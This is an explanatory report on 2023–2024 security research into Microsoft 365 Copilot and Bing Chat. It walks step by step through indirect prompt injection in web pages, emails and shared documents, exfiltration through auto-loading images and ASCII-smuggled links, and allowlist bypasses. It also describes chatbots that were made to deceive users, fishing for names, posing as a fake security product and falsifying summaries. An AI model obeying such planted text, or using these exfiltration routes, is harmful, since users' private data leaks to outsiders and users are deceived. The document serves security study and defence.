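# Security research on Microsoft 365 Copilot before EchoLeak, 2023 to 2024

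## How Microsoft 365 Copilot reads mail and files, and why their text can steer it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid assistant for office workers. It uses a large language model to answer questions and draft text, drawing on the user's emails, Teams messages, calendar and files, some of which come from people outside the company. In 2023 and 2024, security researchers showed that an outsider could write an email or document whose text made Copilot give false answers, or search the mailbox for secrets and put them into a link to the attacker's site. Other researchers studied what an intruder could do with Copilot after taking over an employee's account. Aim Labs, a security research team, found EchoLeak, the best-known attack on Copilot, in January 2025, according to the paper *EchoLeak* (2025). All the attacks by outsiders depend on how Copilot fetches text and what the model does with it.

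### The product and its namesakes

Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot on March 16, 2023, when a small group of customers was already testing it. It ran on models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and came in two forms. One was built into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. The other was a separate chat, first called Business Chat, that worked across all of a user's data.

Foley (2023) reported in *Microsoft to start selling Microsoft 365 Copilot on November 1* that a paid private test of the product with 600 companies began in June 2023. In September, Microsoft announced that large companies could buy it from November 1 at $30 per user per month. Microsoft told its resellers that the minimum order would be 300 seats, a requirement it dropped on January 15, 2024, when it extended sales to businesses of all sizes. Two days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw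 in the product, according to the timeline in *Microsoft Copilot* (2024), a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

The name "Copilot" is confusing in research from these years. Microsoft sold Microsoft 365 Copilot for a time as "Copilot for Microsoft 365", and in November 2023 it renamed its web chatbot, Bing Chat, to just "Copilot". A "Copilot vulnerability" from this period may therefore concern a product that did not read company mail.

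| Product | Buyer and price | What it could read |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Copilot from November 2023) | Anyone, free | The web |
| Bing Chat Enterprise (also Copilot from November 2023) | Companies, $5 per user per month or as part of larger Microsoft 365 plans | The web, with a promise not to save chats |
| Copilot Pro (from January 2024) | Individuals, $20 per month | The web, and content in the subscriber's personal Office apps |
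| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Companies, $30 per user per month | The user's work mail, chats, calendar and files, and the web |
| Copilot Studio (from November 2023) | Companies, included with Microsoft 365 Copilot | Whatever data its user connects |

Copilot Studio is a toolkit that companies use to build their own chatbots with little programming and to add functions to Microsoft 365 Copilot through plugins. Only the plugins matter for attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot itself.

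### One request, from question to answer

A language model has no built-in information about a particular company's mailbox, but that information can be supplied in the prompt. Microsoft demonstrated the method in a 2023 video. The presenter asked Bing Chat what color shirt she was wearing, and it replied that it could not see her. She asked again, including a description of her outfit in the question, and it answered correctly. In a new conversation, it could no longer answer.

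When a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, software finds relevant material and adds it to the prompt, the text sent to the model, before the model answers. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), though Microsoft usually calls it grounding. Microsoft does not train the model on a customer's data, so the data reaches the model only through prompts. The product still works this way in 2026, as Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* explains.

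The account below describes what happens when a user asks Copilot to "summarize my emails". It combines Microsoft's 2024 documentation with Zenity Labs' *Inside Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Zenity sells security products for AI assistants, but its account of these basic steps mostly follows Microsoft's.

1. The user types the request into a Copilot chat, for example in Teams or on the Microsoft 365 website. The request goes first to the orchestrator, a set of programs that selects which functions to run and passes results from one to the next. It makes some of these selections by putting a question to the model.
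2. The orchestrator searches Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches a customer's emails, chats, meetings and files, along with information about how people and documents relate to one another. A second tool, the semantic index, stores content as lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that a search can find a relevant message even if it shares no words with the question. Here the search returns a batch of emails.
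3. The orchestrator assembles a new and much longer prompt. It contains Microsoft's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails.
4. The model processes this prompt and writes a summary.
5. Other software checks the summary for harmful content and for compliance with company rules, and may query Graph again. The user then sees the answer, with citations that open the original emails.

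Zenity Labs notes that Copilot can run several searches for one request and base later searches on earlier results. So the text of a retrieved email can affect which other emails Copilot fetches.

A short question can also bring in a lot of text. In Microsoft's video, a user asks whether anything happened yesterday with Fabrikam, a fictional company, and the orchestrator finds an email thread from a colleague, a project checklist, a planning presentation and a record that someone had shared a contract. Text from all of these can end up in one prompt. Copilot read far less in some other parts of the product. When a user opened it inside a single Teams chat, it used only that chat, up to 30 days back, and could not reach emails or files. An attacker's chances therefore depended partly on where the user asked the question.

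### Whose permissions, and whose text

Copilot searches with the permissions of the person who asks, so if an employee cannot open the payroll file, Copilot cannot quote it to them. Microsoft says in its 2024 privacy documentation that Copilot shows users only data they already have permission to view, and the semantic index applies the same limit.

This is a sensible rule against snooping colleagues, but it does little against planted text because it checks only whether the user is allowed to read a document, regardless of who wrote it. Kat is allowed to read a stranger's email in her inbox, so it passes the check as easily as a message from her manager.

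The permissions also help the attacker. Copilot's search tool runs with Kat's access, so an outsider whose text gains control of Copilot can have it open files they could never open themselves. Security engineers call this kind of flaw a "confused deputy", in which a program with many privileges makes a request for someone who has few.

Attackers could get text to Copilot through several kinds of outside content. Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) lists email, calendar invitations and Teams messages, and adds that Copilot could read an outsider's Teams message before the user had accepted it. Embrace The Red adds shared documents, since an attacker can share a file with someone who never asked for it, and the file then becomes available to that person's Copilot. Microsoft later publicly acknowledged that emails and shared documents can carry such attacks. Zenity is the only source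 for the claim about unaccepted Teams messages. It has a commercial interest in reporting such dangers, but it showed its work to Microsoft before publication.

By default, Copilot could do little once it had read something. Zenity Labs describes two built-in search functions, one for company data and one for the web, and the ability to print references to sources. For a web search, Copilot sent a query to Bing and received what Bing had stored about the matching pages, but it did not visit the pages. Zenity Labs says this limit was meant to prevent data theft. Visiting a web page tells its owner which address was requested, so an assistant that could open any address could send out stolen text by writing it into one.

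The query itself still left Microsoft 365. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user mentions a possible acquisition of Fabrikam and asks for a report on its finances. Copilot sends Bing only two short queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", neither of which reveals the acquisition. But according to the same page, queries may draw on the user's Microsoft 365 data as well as the question. Administrators and users could both switch web search off.

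Plugins widened the range of actions Copilot could take. Depending on what a company installed, a plugin could send email, delete files or change customer records. Without one, Copilot in Outlook could draft a reply, but the user had to send it. The orchestrator chose among plugins by comparing the request, and any data it had already fetched, with the developers' descriptions of each plugin.

### Why the model follows text in an email

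In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in content that a model will read. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker types them into the chat.) Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They described two broad ways of delivering the text. An attacker could leave it on a web page and wait for a search to find it, or send it to the victim, for instance by email. They named the new email programs with built-in language models as targets for the second method, and cited Microsoft 365 Copilot, which almost nobody could buy at the time.

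The weakness resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, such as the box for a surname, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the surname to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The line may work because the model processes it as the same kind of text as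 the recruiter's request.

Developers mark the parts of a prompt by wrapping the user's words in one kind of tag and retrieved material in another. They also train newer models to rank instructions by source, so that a user's request outranks anything in a document. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) notes that early models had no such training and learned to follow instructions but not which ones to ignore. This training method dates from 2024, a year after Microsoft announced Copilot with GPT-4.

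Even with that training, the tags are weak. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which tag was present. Because only the tags varied, the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect. The researchers then wrapped a whole conversation about gardening, including a model's own reasoning, in tags for user text. The classifiers still rated the reasoning passages, on average, 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning, the same score as with correct tags, because the style of the text affected the model's internal activity more than the tags did.

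Ye and colleagues used planted text in 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out private data. The success rate rose from 2% when the text registered least strongly as coming from a trusted source to 70% when it registered most strongly.

These experiments used models newer than the ones in Copilot in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages do not apply to those earlier models. But if models trained against the problem still treat a document's text as if it came from the user, models from before that training are unlikely to have done better. Microsoft (2025) gives a similar explanation, in which an application joins outside text to the user's request before passing it to the model, and calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of current language models.

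### Entry, control and exit

To attack a model successfully with text it might follow, an attacker needs entry, control and an exit. Entry is a way to get the text into the prompt. Control means that the model follows the text over its standing instructions and the user's request. An exit is a way to send data out or cause harm by some other route. Zenity Labs sets out the same conditions and compares them with those for remote code execution, the kind of flaw that lets an outsider run programs on someone else's computer.

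An attacker's email had no effect on Copilot until a search retrieved it, so the attacker had to predict the subject of the victim's request, though not its exact words. Zenity Labs points out that this was easy because Microsoft offered ready-made prompts, and the first was a request to summarize the user's email.

Attackers steered Copilot through the wording of the planted text, which Microsoft's filters tried to catch. Getting data out was often harder because Copilot had few functions. Microsoft's 2025 account describes the main ways to do it. In one, the planted text makes the model include an image in its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen text, so the victim's browser sends the text to that server when it loads the image. In another, the model writes an ordinary link with the stolen text in its address. A plugin or other function that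 contacts an outside service can also send data out.

Some attacks need no such route. If Copilot answers a question about a supplier with the attacker's bank account number, the harm begins when an employee pays into that account. Planted text that only makes Copilot talk like a pirate has reached Copilot and controlled its output, but may hurt no one. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, and several of its disagreements with researchers were about which injections meet that test.

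An attack is zero-click if data leaves during ordinary use of the assistant, and one-click if the victim must also click a link. The standard way to send data out in a zero-click attack is through an image that loads automatically. Bing Chat had this weakness in 2023 until Microsoft fixed it, and EchoLeak used such an image against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Rehberger's attack of early 2024 was one-click because it relied on a link.

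The term "zero-click" can be slightly misleading, because the victim of such an attack on Copilot still has to ask it something before the planted text reaches the model. But the victim doesn't have to do anything unusual or careless. A one-click attack also requires the victim to click a link, which gives them one more chance to notice the attack. It is less certain how much this helps, because the link appears in an answer from the company's own assistant and the attacker can choose the words around it.

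## Bing Chat in 2023: hidden web text and images that sent data out

In the first half of 2023, few people outside Microsoft could test Microsoft 365 Copilot, but researchers could test Bing Chat, the company's free web chatbot. Bing Chat was also vulnerable to planted text, and for a few months attackers had an easy way to send data out of it. Microsoft blocked that method in June 2023, before Microsoft 365 Copilot went on sale, so researchers who attacked the newer product had to find another.

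### Instructions hidden in web pages

Greshake and colleagues first tried indirect prompt injection on applications they had built themselves, before Bing Chat existed. They got access to Bing Chat only after posting the first version of their paper, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Their Bing Chat demonstration was public by March 1, 2023, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it in his blog post *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot 15 days later.

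The attack used the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page open beside it if the user allowed it. Greshake told Vice that Bing inserted some of the page's content when a conversation began, so planted text could reach the model whatever the user asked. An attacker could hide the text from the user by setting it in a font of size zero or putting it in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. The attacker didn't need to own the site, because they could plant the instructions by posting them in a reader comment.

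In one test, the planted text told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked in turn about the user's plans for the day, their work, and whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website, with an access code supposedly generated from the name, and urged the user to click. The researchers had not scripted the conversation. If the user held back the name at first, Bing Chat could ask again later.

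The paper covers three kinds of system:

| System | Where the researchers put the text | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, in the Edge sidebar | Web pages stored on their own computers | Asked for personal details, offered phishing links, gave false summaries, hid results from *The New York Times*, promoted a camera brand, or stopped giving useful answers |
| Mock assistants, mostly built on GPT-4 | Prepared emails, web pages and saved notes | Sent the planted email on to every contact, fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server, or picked up old instructions from memory in a new session |
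| GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code | Comments in a software package | Changed its suggestions, though much less effectively inside larger programs |

The mock email assistant was the closest of these to Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked it to check for new mail, it read the planted message and sent a copy to everyone in the user's address book. An assistant that read one of those copies could then do the same. The researchers compared this to a computer worm. Microsoft 365 Copilot could not have sent the copies without an email plugin.

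Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to ignore its rules, but it followed the same sort of text when it came from a web page. Greshake and colleagues concluded that Microsoft seemed to filter what users typed and what the model wrote, but not the outside material it read. They also gave Bing Chat instructions written in Base64, a standard code that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols, and it decoded and followed them.

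The paper gives no success rates. The researchers say their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left in their spelling mistakes to show how little skill this took. To avoid affecting strangers, they did not publish planted text where Bing's search engine might find it, so they did not show that an attack could reach Bing Chat through a live search result. They expected this to work, and mentioned people who had put instructions for chatbots on their personal pages. They reported the problem to Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action to protect customers and that the technique worked only in a preview version of Edge.

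### An image that sends data as it loads

The attacker could steal the journalist's name only if the victim clicked a link. Johann Rehberger found a way to steal data without a click, and on April 8, 2023 he reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles vulnerability reports for Microsoft products.

His attack relied on the way chatbots format their answers. Many write in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark formatting. A short piece of Markdown code containing a web address inserts an image. The chat window converts the code into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser then fetches the image from that address.

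Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes the attack, which works as follows:

1. The attacker leaves instructions in a comment or an advertisement on a web page.
2. The user opens the page and starts talking to Bing Chat, which reads the page and the instructions with it.
3. Bing Chat follows the instructions. In Rehberger's demonstration, they told it to wait for two more turns of the conversation and then write an image into its answer.
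4. The image's address begins with the name of the attacker's server. The model fills in the rest with a summary of the page and the conversation, about 200 characters long and encoded in Base64, along with any passwords or secrets it has found on the page.
5. The chat window turns this into an image, and the browser contacts the attacker's server to fetch it. The request contains the whole address, so the attacker can read it and decode the data.

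The server doesn't have to send back a picture, because the data arrives with the request. Base64 puts the text into a form that suits a web address, though anyone can decode it. Rehberger first had the model assemble the address piece by piece, but later found that he could give it an otherwise complete address with a gap to fill.

In his test, his server received a secret from further down the page. He included the delay to show that the planted text still controlled Bing Chat after the first answer. A delay would also make it harder for a victim to connect a strange image with the page that caused it.

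The attack could take only what Bing Chat could read, which was the open page and the conversation. On a public news article, that might expose little of value. But some pages show a user's private information next to text from strangers, and people type sensitive things into chatbots. The same method of sending data out would be far more dangerous in an assistant that can search a mailbox. Rehberger showed one working case on a page he had prepared and did not measure how often the attack succeeded, but Microsoft acknowledged the flaw and fixed it.

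Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, had found a few days earlier that images could also send data out of ChatGPT. Rehberger's post *ChatGPT Plugins* dates Samoilenko's discovery to the end of March 2023 and his own independent discovery to early April. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes a different way to deliver the instructions. A malicious website added them to any text that a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then pasted the text into ChatGPT without checking it. ChatGPT's answer included a transparent image one pixel wide, which the user would be very unlikely to notice. The instructions could also tell ChatGPT to add such an image to every later answer, so that each new question went to the attacker as well.

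Samoilenko reported that the same prompt sometimes worked and sometimes failed, partly because ChatGPT's answers vary at random. He could easily get ChatGPT to send the user's earlier questions or code, but found it very difficult to extract passwords or access keys. If ChatGPT was running slowly, the user might also see the long address appear. He recommended that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from displaying Markdown images at all.

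OpenAI did not take this advice. Rehberger reported the problem to the company on April 9, the day after his report to Microsoft. According to *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI replied that the images were a feature and that it planned no changes. The company started to limit the problem only in December 2023, according to an update to Willison (2023), a post also titled *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.

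### Microsoft's fix and the trouble with lists of trusted sites

Microsoft told Rehberger on June 15, 2023 that it had fixed the flaw, just under ten weeks after his report. His earlier attacks no longer worked. He did not know everything Microsoft had changed, but he saw that Bing Chat now had a Content Security Policy (CSP).

A CSP is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page. The rules list the sites from which the page may load images, scripts and other resources, and the list can differ for each type. The browser does not request images from sites that are not listed. Bing Chat's new policy allowed images from a few of Microsoft's own Bing sites, so that it could still display pictures such as those that users had asked it to create.

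The block did not stop planted text from taking over the model. Bing Chat might still write an image address containing stolen data, but the browser would not contact the attacker's server. In its 2025 account of its defenses, Microsoft credits Rehberger with reporting the image flaw and calls the block deterministic, meaning that it holds however the model behaves. A filter that tries to recognize malicious instructions is weaker protection because it will miss some of them.

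Rehberger's test site also seemed to be on a list of sites banned in Bing Chat, and he said he would have to move his tests elsewhere. An attacker could move just as easily, which makes a list of banned sites much easier to get around than a list of permitted ones.

But a list of permitted sites can be too broad. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, recommends CSP as an extra layer of defense and warns against relying on it as the first. It also says that a policy protects against exfiltration only as well as its least restrictive list. If a developer allows images from anywhere but blocks every other kind of resource, data can still leave in an image address, as it did from Bing Chat.

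A list of allowed sites can also fail if a trusted company owns them all but lets outsiders run programs on them. Rehberger exploited this in Google's chatbot Bard in September 2023, after brainstorming with Kai Greshake and the researcher Joseph Thacker. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains that Google's policy blocked images from his own server but allowed them from any address under google.com. Google's Apps Script service let anyone write a small program and run it at a Google address. Rehberger wrote one that copied incoming data into a Google document. He planted instructions in another document that made Bard write an image pointing to his program, and the browser made the request because the address was on the list.

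Rehberger reported this on September 19, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. Google had left its policy unchanged and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that a new filter was keeping data out of the image addresses.

Security researchers already knew that such lists were hard to maintain. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined the sites from which 26,011 different policies across the web allowed scripts. In about 76% of the policies, those lists let an attacker get around the protection. Of the 15 sites that developers most often trusted for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use. The percentages don't apply to images, which attackers exploit differently, but allowing images from a big site is risky for a similar reason. The site hosts many services, and a developer who trusts the whole site has rarely checked them all.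 Bing Chat's short list left less room for this problem than Google's did, but in 2025 *EchoLeak* got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a Teams address that Copilot's policy allowed.

Even so, Microsoft acted early. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, written in 2026, Rehberger called it "the first vendor to acknowledge and address the vulnerability", ahead of the companies behind Claude, Bard and ChatGPT. The dates for Google and OpenAI support this. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a variant in another Microsoft AI service, which the company also fixed.

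In early 2024, Rehberger looked for a way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Embrace The Red, he believed images could no longer be used for this, so he used a clickable link, which a list of permitted image sites does not block.

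## Early 2024: documents and emails that took over Copilot's replies

Rehberger published his first demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot in *Who Am I?*, an Embrace The Red post that Willison (2024) linked to on March 3, 2024. It describes a Word document and an email that each let an attacker control Copilot's replies. Neither sent any data out, but the user got either a false answer or no useful answer. Rehberger had already shown Microsoft privately that an attacker could steal mail through the same weakness, but he did not publish that method until August.

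### A fake security product inside Copilot

Rehberger kept the Word document in OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. When a user had Copilot analyze it, Copilot followed instructions in the text, took on the role of a scammer and called itself "Microsoft Defender for Copirate". Microsoft Defender is a real family of security products, and "Copirate" is Rehberger's joke, which a real attacker would leave out.

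Rehberger wrote that this was not fundamentally new. Greshake and colleagues had made Bing Chat pursue a stranger's aims a year earlier. The difference was that an employee would see the scam in the company's own assistant, in reply to a question about a work file. Rehberger did not test whether anyone would believe it.

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, describes a more polished version, in which instructions in an email made Copilot add a fake security alert, with a link, to an otherwise normal summary. Permiso argues that people who have learned to distrust emails still trust Copilot's summaries. This seems likely, but Permiso sells security products and offers no measurements of how users reacted.

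The false identity could also last beyond one reply. A chatbot's prompt usually includes the earlier conversation, so the model may process the attacker's instructions again with each new question. Rehberger noted that the attacker keeps control for as long as the instructions remain in the prompt. In 2025, Microsoft gave Copilot a memory that carries over between conversations, and Embrace The Red describes how Rehberger used planted text to store false facts about the user in this memory. Microsoft told him in December 2025 that it had fixed this.

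### False answers and refused answers

Security engineers commonly sort harms by whether they affect confidentiality (private information stays private), integrity (nobody improperly changes information) or availability (people can use information when they need it). In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) applied these categories to attacks on language models, including his own on Copilot.

In his example of lost integrity, Copilot's summary of a biography of Albert Einstein replaced the name of a Swiss university with that of an American one, though the stored text did not change. In his example of lost availability, an email made Copilot refuse to summarize it. The recipient could still open and read the email, so this is much milder than losing it. The damage depends on how much people rely on Copilot to tell them what is in their mail.

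A small change to Copilot's reply can be more dangerous than a dramatic one. Users may well be suspicious if Copilot claims to be a security product, but one wrong name in an otherwise accurate summary gives them no reason to check. They may also act on a wrong payment date.

Attacks of this kind still worked through Word in 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Håkon Måløy, who hid instructions in a document that a user then gave Copilot as source material for a new one. Copilot altered the new document and could copy the instructions into it, so anyone who later used that document as a source could spread them further. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, the hidden text could halve the figures in a financial report, and two fixes by Microsoft did not remove the underlying flaw. Colleagues who never used Copilot may then read the false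 information in the finished file.

### One email, different results

Rehberger noticed that Copilot offered attackers something similar to "whoami", a command intruders often run first after breaking into a computer to see whose account they are using. Copilot's prompt included the user's name, and Copilot also had access to information about their job title and manager. The attacker couldn't see these details but could use them in a conditional prompt injection, which is planted text that asks the model to act only if a stated condition holds.

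To test it, Rehberger sent the same email to himself and two friends, whom he calls Recipient B and Recipient C. Most of it was the Einstein biography. It also contained a separate instruction for each of the three, identified by name. They joined a video call, and each had Copilot analyze the email, using the versions built into Teams and the Edge browser. For the two friends, it worked like this:

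1. Recipient B asks Copilot about the email. The prompt now holds B's name, B's request and the whole email, including the instructions meant for other people.
2. The model connects the name with the instruction for B and follows it. B reads that the message is for someone else and that access is denied, and gets no summary.
3. Recipient C also asks Copilot about the email. The email's text is the same, but the prompt holds C's name.
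4. The model follows the instruction for C. C gets a summary of the biography with a few emojis and the wrong university.

Rehberger himself received a greeting from "Copirate" instead of a summary. The refusal B received was text that Rehberger had written in advance. It made B seem to have failed an access check, but no such check existed.

Rehberger suggested that an attacker could go further and send an email that took effect only when the chief executive looked at it. The test did not quite show this, because all three recipients had their own instruction. A fourth recipient with no instruction would have shown whether Copilot gave everyone else a normal summary. A model that can distinguish three names can probably distinguish one name from all others. But it might also mention in an ordinary summary that the email contains instructions for somebody else, which would give the attack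 away. Copilot did something like this with Recipient C, whose summary began with a long explanation of the task. Rehberger thought an attacker could easily shorten the explanation.

The condition can be a role instead of a name. Rehberger gave the example of instructions that apply only to managers, which would suit an attacker who knows how a company works but not who works there. He also suggested making the result depend on what the user asks for, such as a summary or a translation.

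Targeting one person makes an attack harder to investigate. If the chief executive reports a strange summary and an IT worker asks Copilot about the same email, Copilot may give a good answer because the attack targets only the chief executive. The IT worker would have to read the email itself, including any hidden text, to find the cause.

Automated defenses can fail for the same reason. Some of them run the assistant on a substitute task and check whether outside text changes what it does. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several authors from MSRC, points out that a conditional instruction stays inactive if the substitute task does not meet its condition. The researchers examined nine collections of test attacks and found that most contained mainly unconditional ones. A defense can therefore score well on such a collection without being tested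 against an attack like Rehberger's.

Chang and colleagues also took 40 existing attacks on an AI office assistant, none of which worked against the recent model they used, and had another model rewrite them. Like the change to Einstein's university, the new versions were conditional, stayed on the topic of the user's request, and changed the content of the assistant's work but not which actions it took.

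| Protection | Rewritten attacks that succeeded, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None added | 7 |
| MELON, which compares the assistant's behavior with and without the user's real request | 8 |
| A small classifier that looks for injected instructions | 3 |
| PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove them | 3 |
| CaMeL, which keeps planning separate from untrusted text | 1 |

CaMeL stopped almost all the attacks, but with it the assistant completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. Because the researchers changed three properties at once, the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the conditions. It does show that a model can resist every attack in a standard set and still follow subtler ones.

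### How reliable the injections were

Rehberger wrote that language models usually but not always follow instructions, and that attackers have the same trouble wording them as everyone else. He did not say how many versions of the email he tried or how often the final one failed. The attack worked on all three recipients, but three successes are too few to estimate reliably how often it would work on strangers.

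The test also made it more likely that the email would reach Copilot, because the recipients knew which email to ask about. A real victim would have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email, but would not have to click a link, open an attachment or approve anything. Someone who read the email without Copilot would not be affected by the injection and would see the instructions, which Rehberger had left visible to keep the demonstration simple. He mentioned hiding them in tiny or pale type, in invisible characters or in the middle of a long text. A long email also helps the attacker because people are more likely to want a summary of it.

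The result may also have depended on where the user opened Copilot. Permiso compared three ways of summarizing an email in early 2026:

- The Summarize button in Outlook refused when the injected text was obvious. When the email was longer and more natural, the button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes let part of the injected text through.
- The Copilot chat beside the message in Outlook was usually more cautious, though it followed the hidden instructions in some email programs.
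- Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text added.

Permiso gives no success rates, and Microsoft had changed Copilot a great deal since 2024. Still, the differences between the apps are a reason not to assume that an email that worked in Teams and Edge in 2024 would have worked as well in Outlook. According to Permiso, Microsoft reproduced the problem within a week of the report and finished patching it in March 2026.

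### The warning below the answer

Rehberger told Microsoft about the conditional email, although he didn't think the company could do much about it. Microsoft replied that the issue did not require immediate servicing.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) counted an injected instruction as a vulnerability if it made the model perform a completely different task, and gave it a higher severity rating if people other than the attacker saw the result. Rehberger's email appears to meet both conditions, though Microsoft could still have decided that it was not urgent, particularly if it had no reliable fix. In the current version of the classification, Microsoft reserves its two highest ratings for prompt injections that steal another user's data or take privileged actions on their behalf.

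A Microsoft notice to customers describes an "AI accuracy disclaimer" at the bottom of each chat, which reads "AI-generated content may be incorrect." Rehberger considered this disclaimer the main protection against the attack at the time, and in December 2024 he wrote that every vendor seemed to rely on something similar.

The disclaimer prepares users for unintentional errors. As Rehberger pointed out, few would gather from it that a stranger might have written the answer. It also cannot help users identify manipulated answers, because it appears under every answer.

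Some evidence suggests that such warnings make people more careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a randomized experiment in which 400 people answered difficult questions, saw advice from a language model and then answered again. The researchers deliberately made much of the advice wrong, and for some participants they added a sentence asking them to verify it. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 44% of the time without the sentence and 56% of the time with it, a borderline significant difference. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the sentence had a clear effect only if the researchers counted only almost complete acceptance as following the advice.

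Copilot's line probably helps less than the sentence in the experiment did, because that sentence told people to check and Copilot's doesn't ask the user to do anything. The participants had also worked out their own answer before they saw the advice, but someone who asks for a summary usually hasn't read the email and has nothing to compare the summary with. Office workers see the line every day, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. None of the wrong advice in the experiment came from an attacker trying to be believed.

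Opening the original email is a better check, and Copilot's citations make it easy. Recipient C could have found the right university in seconds, but only if they had suspected something was wrong. Rehberger suggested that assistants could also mark passages copied unchanged from a source. This would help with quotations, but less with summaries, which are mostly new wording.

In late 2025, Microsoft announced that the disclaimer in Copilot Chat, its chat assistant for organizations, would be off by default (Microsoft, 2025). It then revised the notice, keeping the disclaimer visible and letting administrators put it in bold and add a link to their own rules on AI.

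## The ASCII smuggling chain: from a malicious email to a link carrying stolen text

The email about Einstein gave its recipients false answers, but its sender received nothing because Copilot's answers stayed on the recipient's screen. In August 2024, Embrace The Red described an attack that Rehberger had been discussing privately with Microsoft since January. Text from an outsider made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into a link. If the victim clicked the link, the stolen text went to the outsider's server.

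The link's address contained the stolen text in characters that most programs do not display. Rehberger calls this ASCII smuggling, after ASCII, the standard that assigns a number to each English letter, digit and common punctuation mark.

### The attack in order

Rehberger built several versions. The one he describes step by step works like this:

1. The attacker writes instructions for Copilot into a document and shares it with the victim through SharePoint or OneDrive. An email containing the same instructions would also do.
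2. The victim asks Copilot for the document's key points. Copilot reads the document, so the instructions enter the prompt.
3. The model follows the instructions, which tell it to find a particular email from the day before.
4. Copilot searches the mailbox, and the text of that email joins the prompt too.
5. The model writes an address on the attacker's website and adds the body of the email to the end of it in invisible characters. Copilot displays the address as a link and reminds the victim to click for details. It leaves out the key points.
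6. The victim clicks. The browser requests that address from the attacker's server, including the invisible part.
7. The attacker takes the address from the server's records and decodes it. Rehberger had already put a free tool online, also called ASCII Smuggler, that does this.

The link could also be an email address. Many mail systems deliver a message normally if the sender adds a plus sign and extra text before the @ sign, and the model can hide stolen text there. A click opens a draft to that address, and if the victim sends the draft, the stolen text goes with it. Rehberger found that this worked in some email programs.

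He recorded two demonstrations for Microsoft. In the first, which he submitted on February 10, 2024, a malicious email made Copilot find sales figures in the mailbox and put them in a link. The second, from March 14, did the same with login codes emailed by the workplace chat service Slack. Unlike sales figures, a login code can let the attacker into another system. But such codes usually expire quickly, so the victim would have to question Copilot and click the link while the code still worked.

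In the version with the shared document, Rehberger knew the title of the email he wanted. A real attacker wouldn't know the title but might not need it, because services send login codes in standard wording that is easy to search for. Rehberger calls the attack reliable but doesn't say how many times he tried it. Microsoft opened a case and spent months on a fix, which is better evidence that the attack worked.

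### A search that the user never asked for

By this time, Rehberger expected Copilot to follow instructions in an email, but he was surprised that they could make it search for more emails. One of his screenshots shows Copilot looking for Slack confirmation codes because of instructions in an email it had just read.

This is automatic tool invocation, in which the assistant follows instructions in retrieved text to run a search or another function without asking the user. Copilot's ability to follow one search with another helps with complicated questions, but it also meant that an instruction in a stranger's email could trigger a search with the victim's permissions.

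Without this step, the attacker could have stolen very little. In the Einstein test, an attacker would have got back little except their own email. The attack on Bing Chat could reach only the open page and the conversation. Once planted text can start a search, the attacker chooses what enters the prompt from everything the victim is allowed to open.

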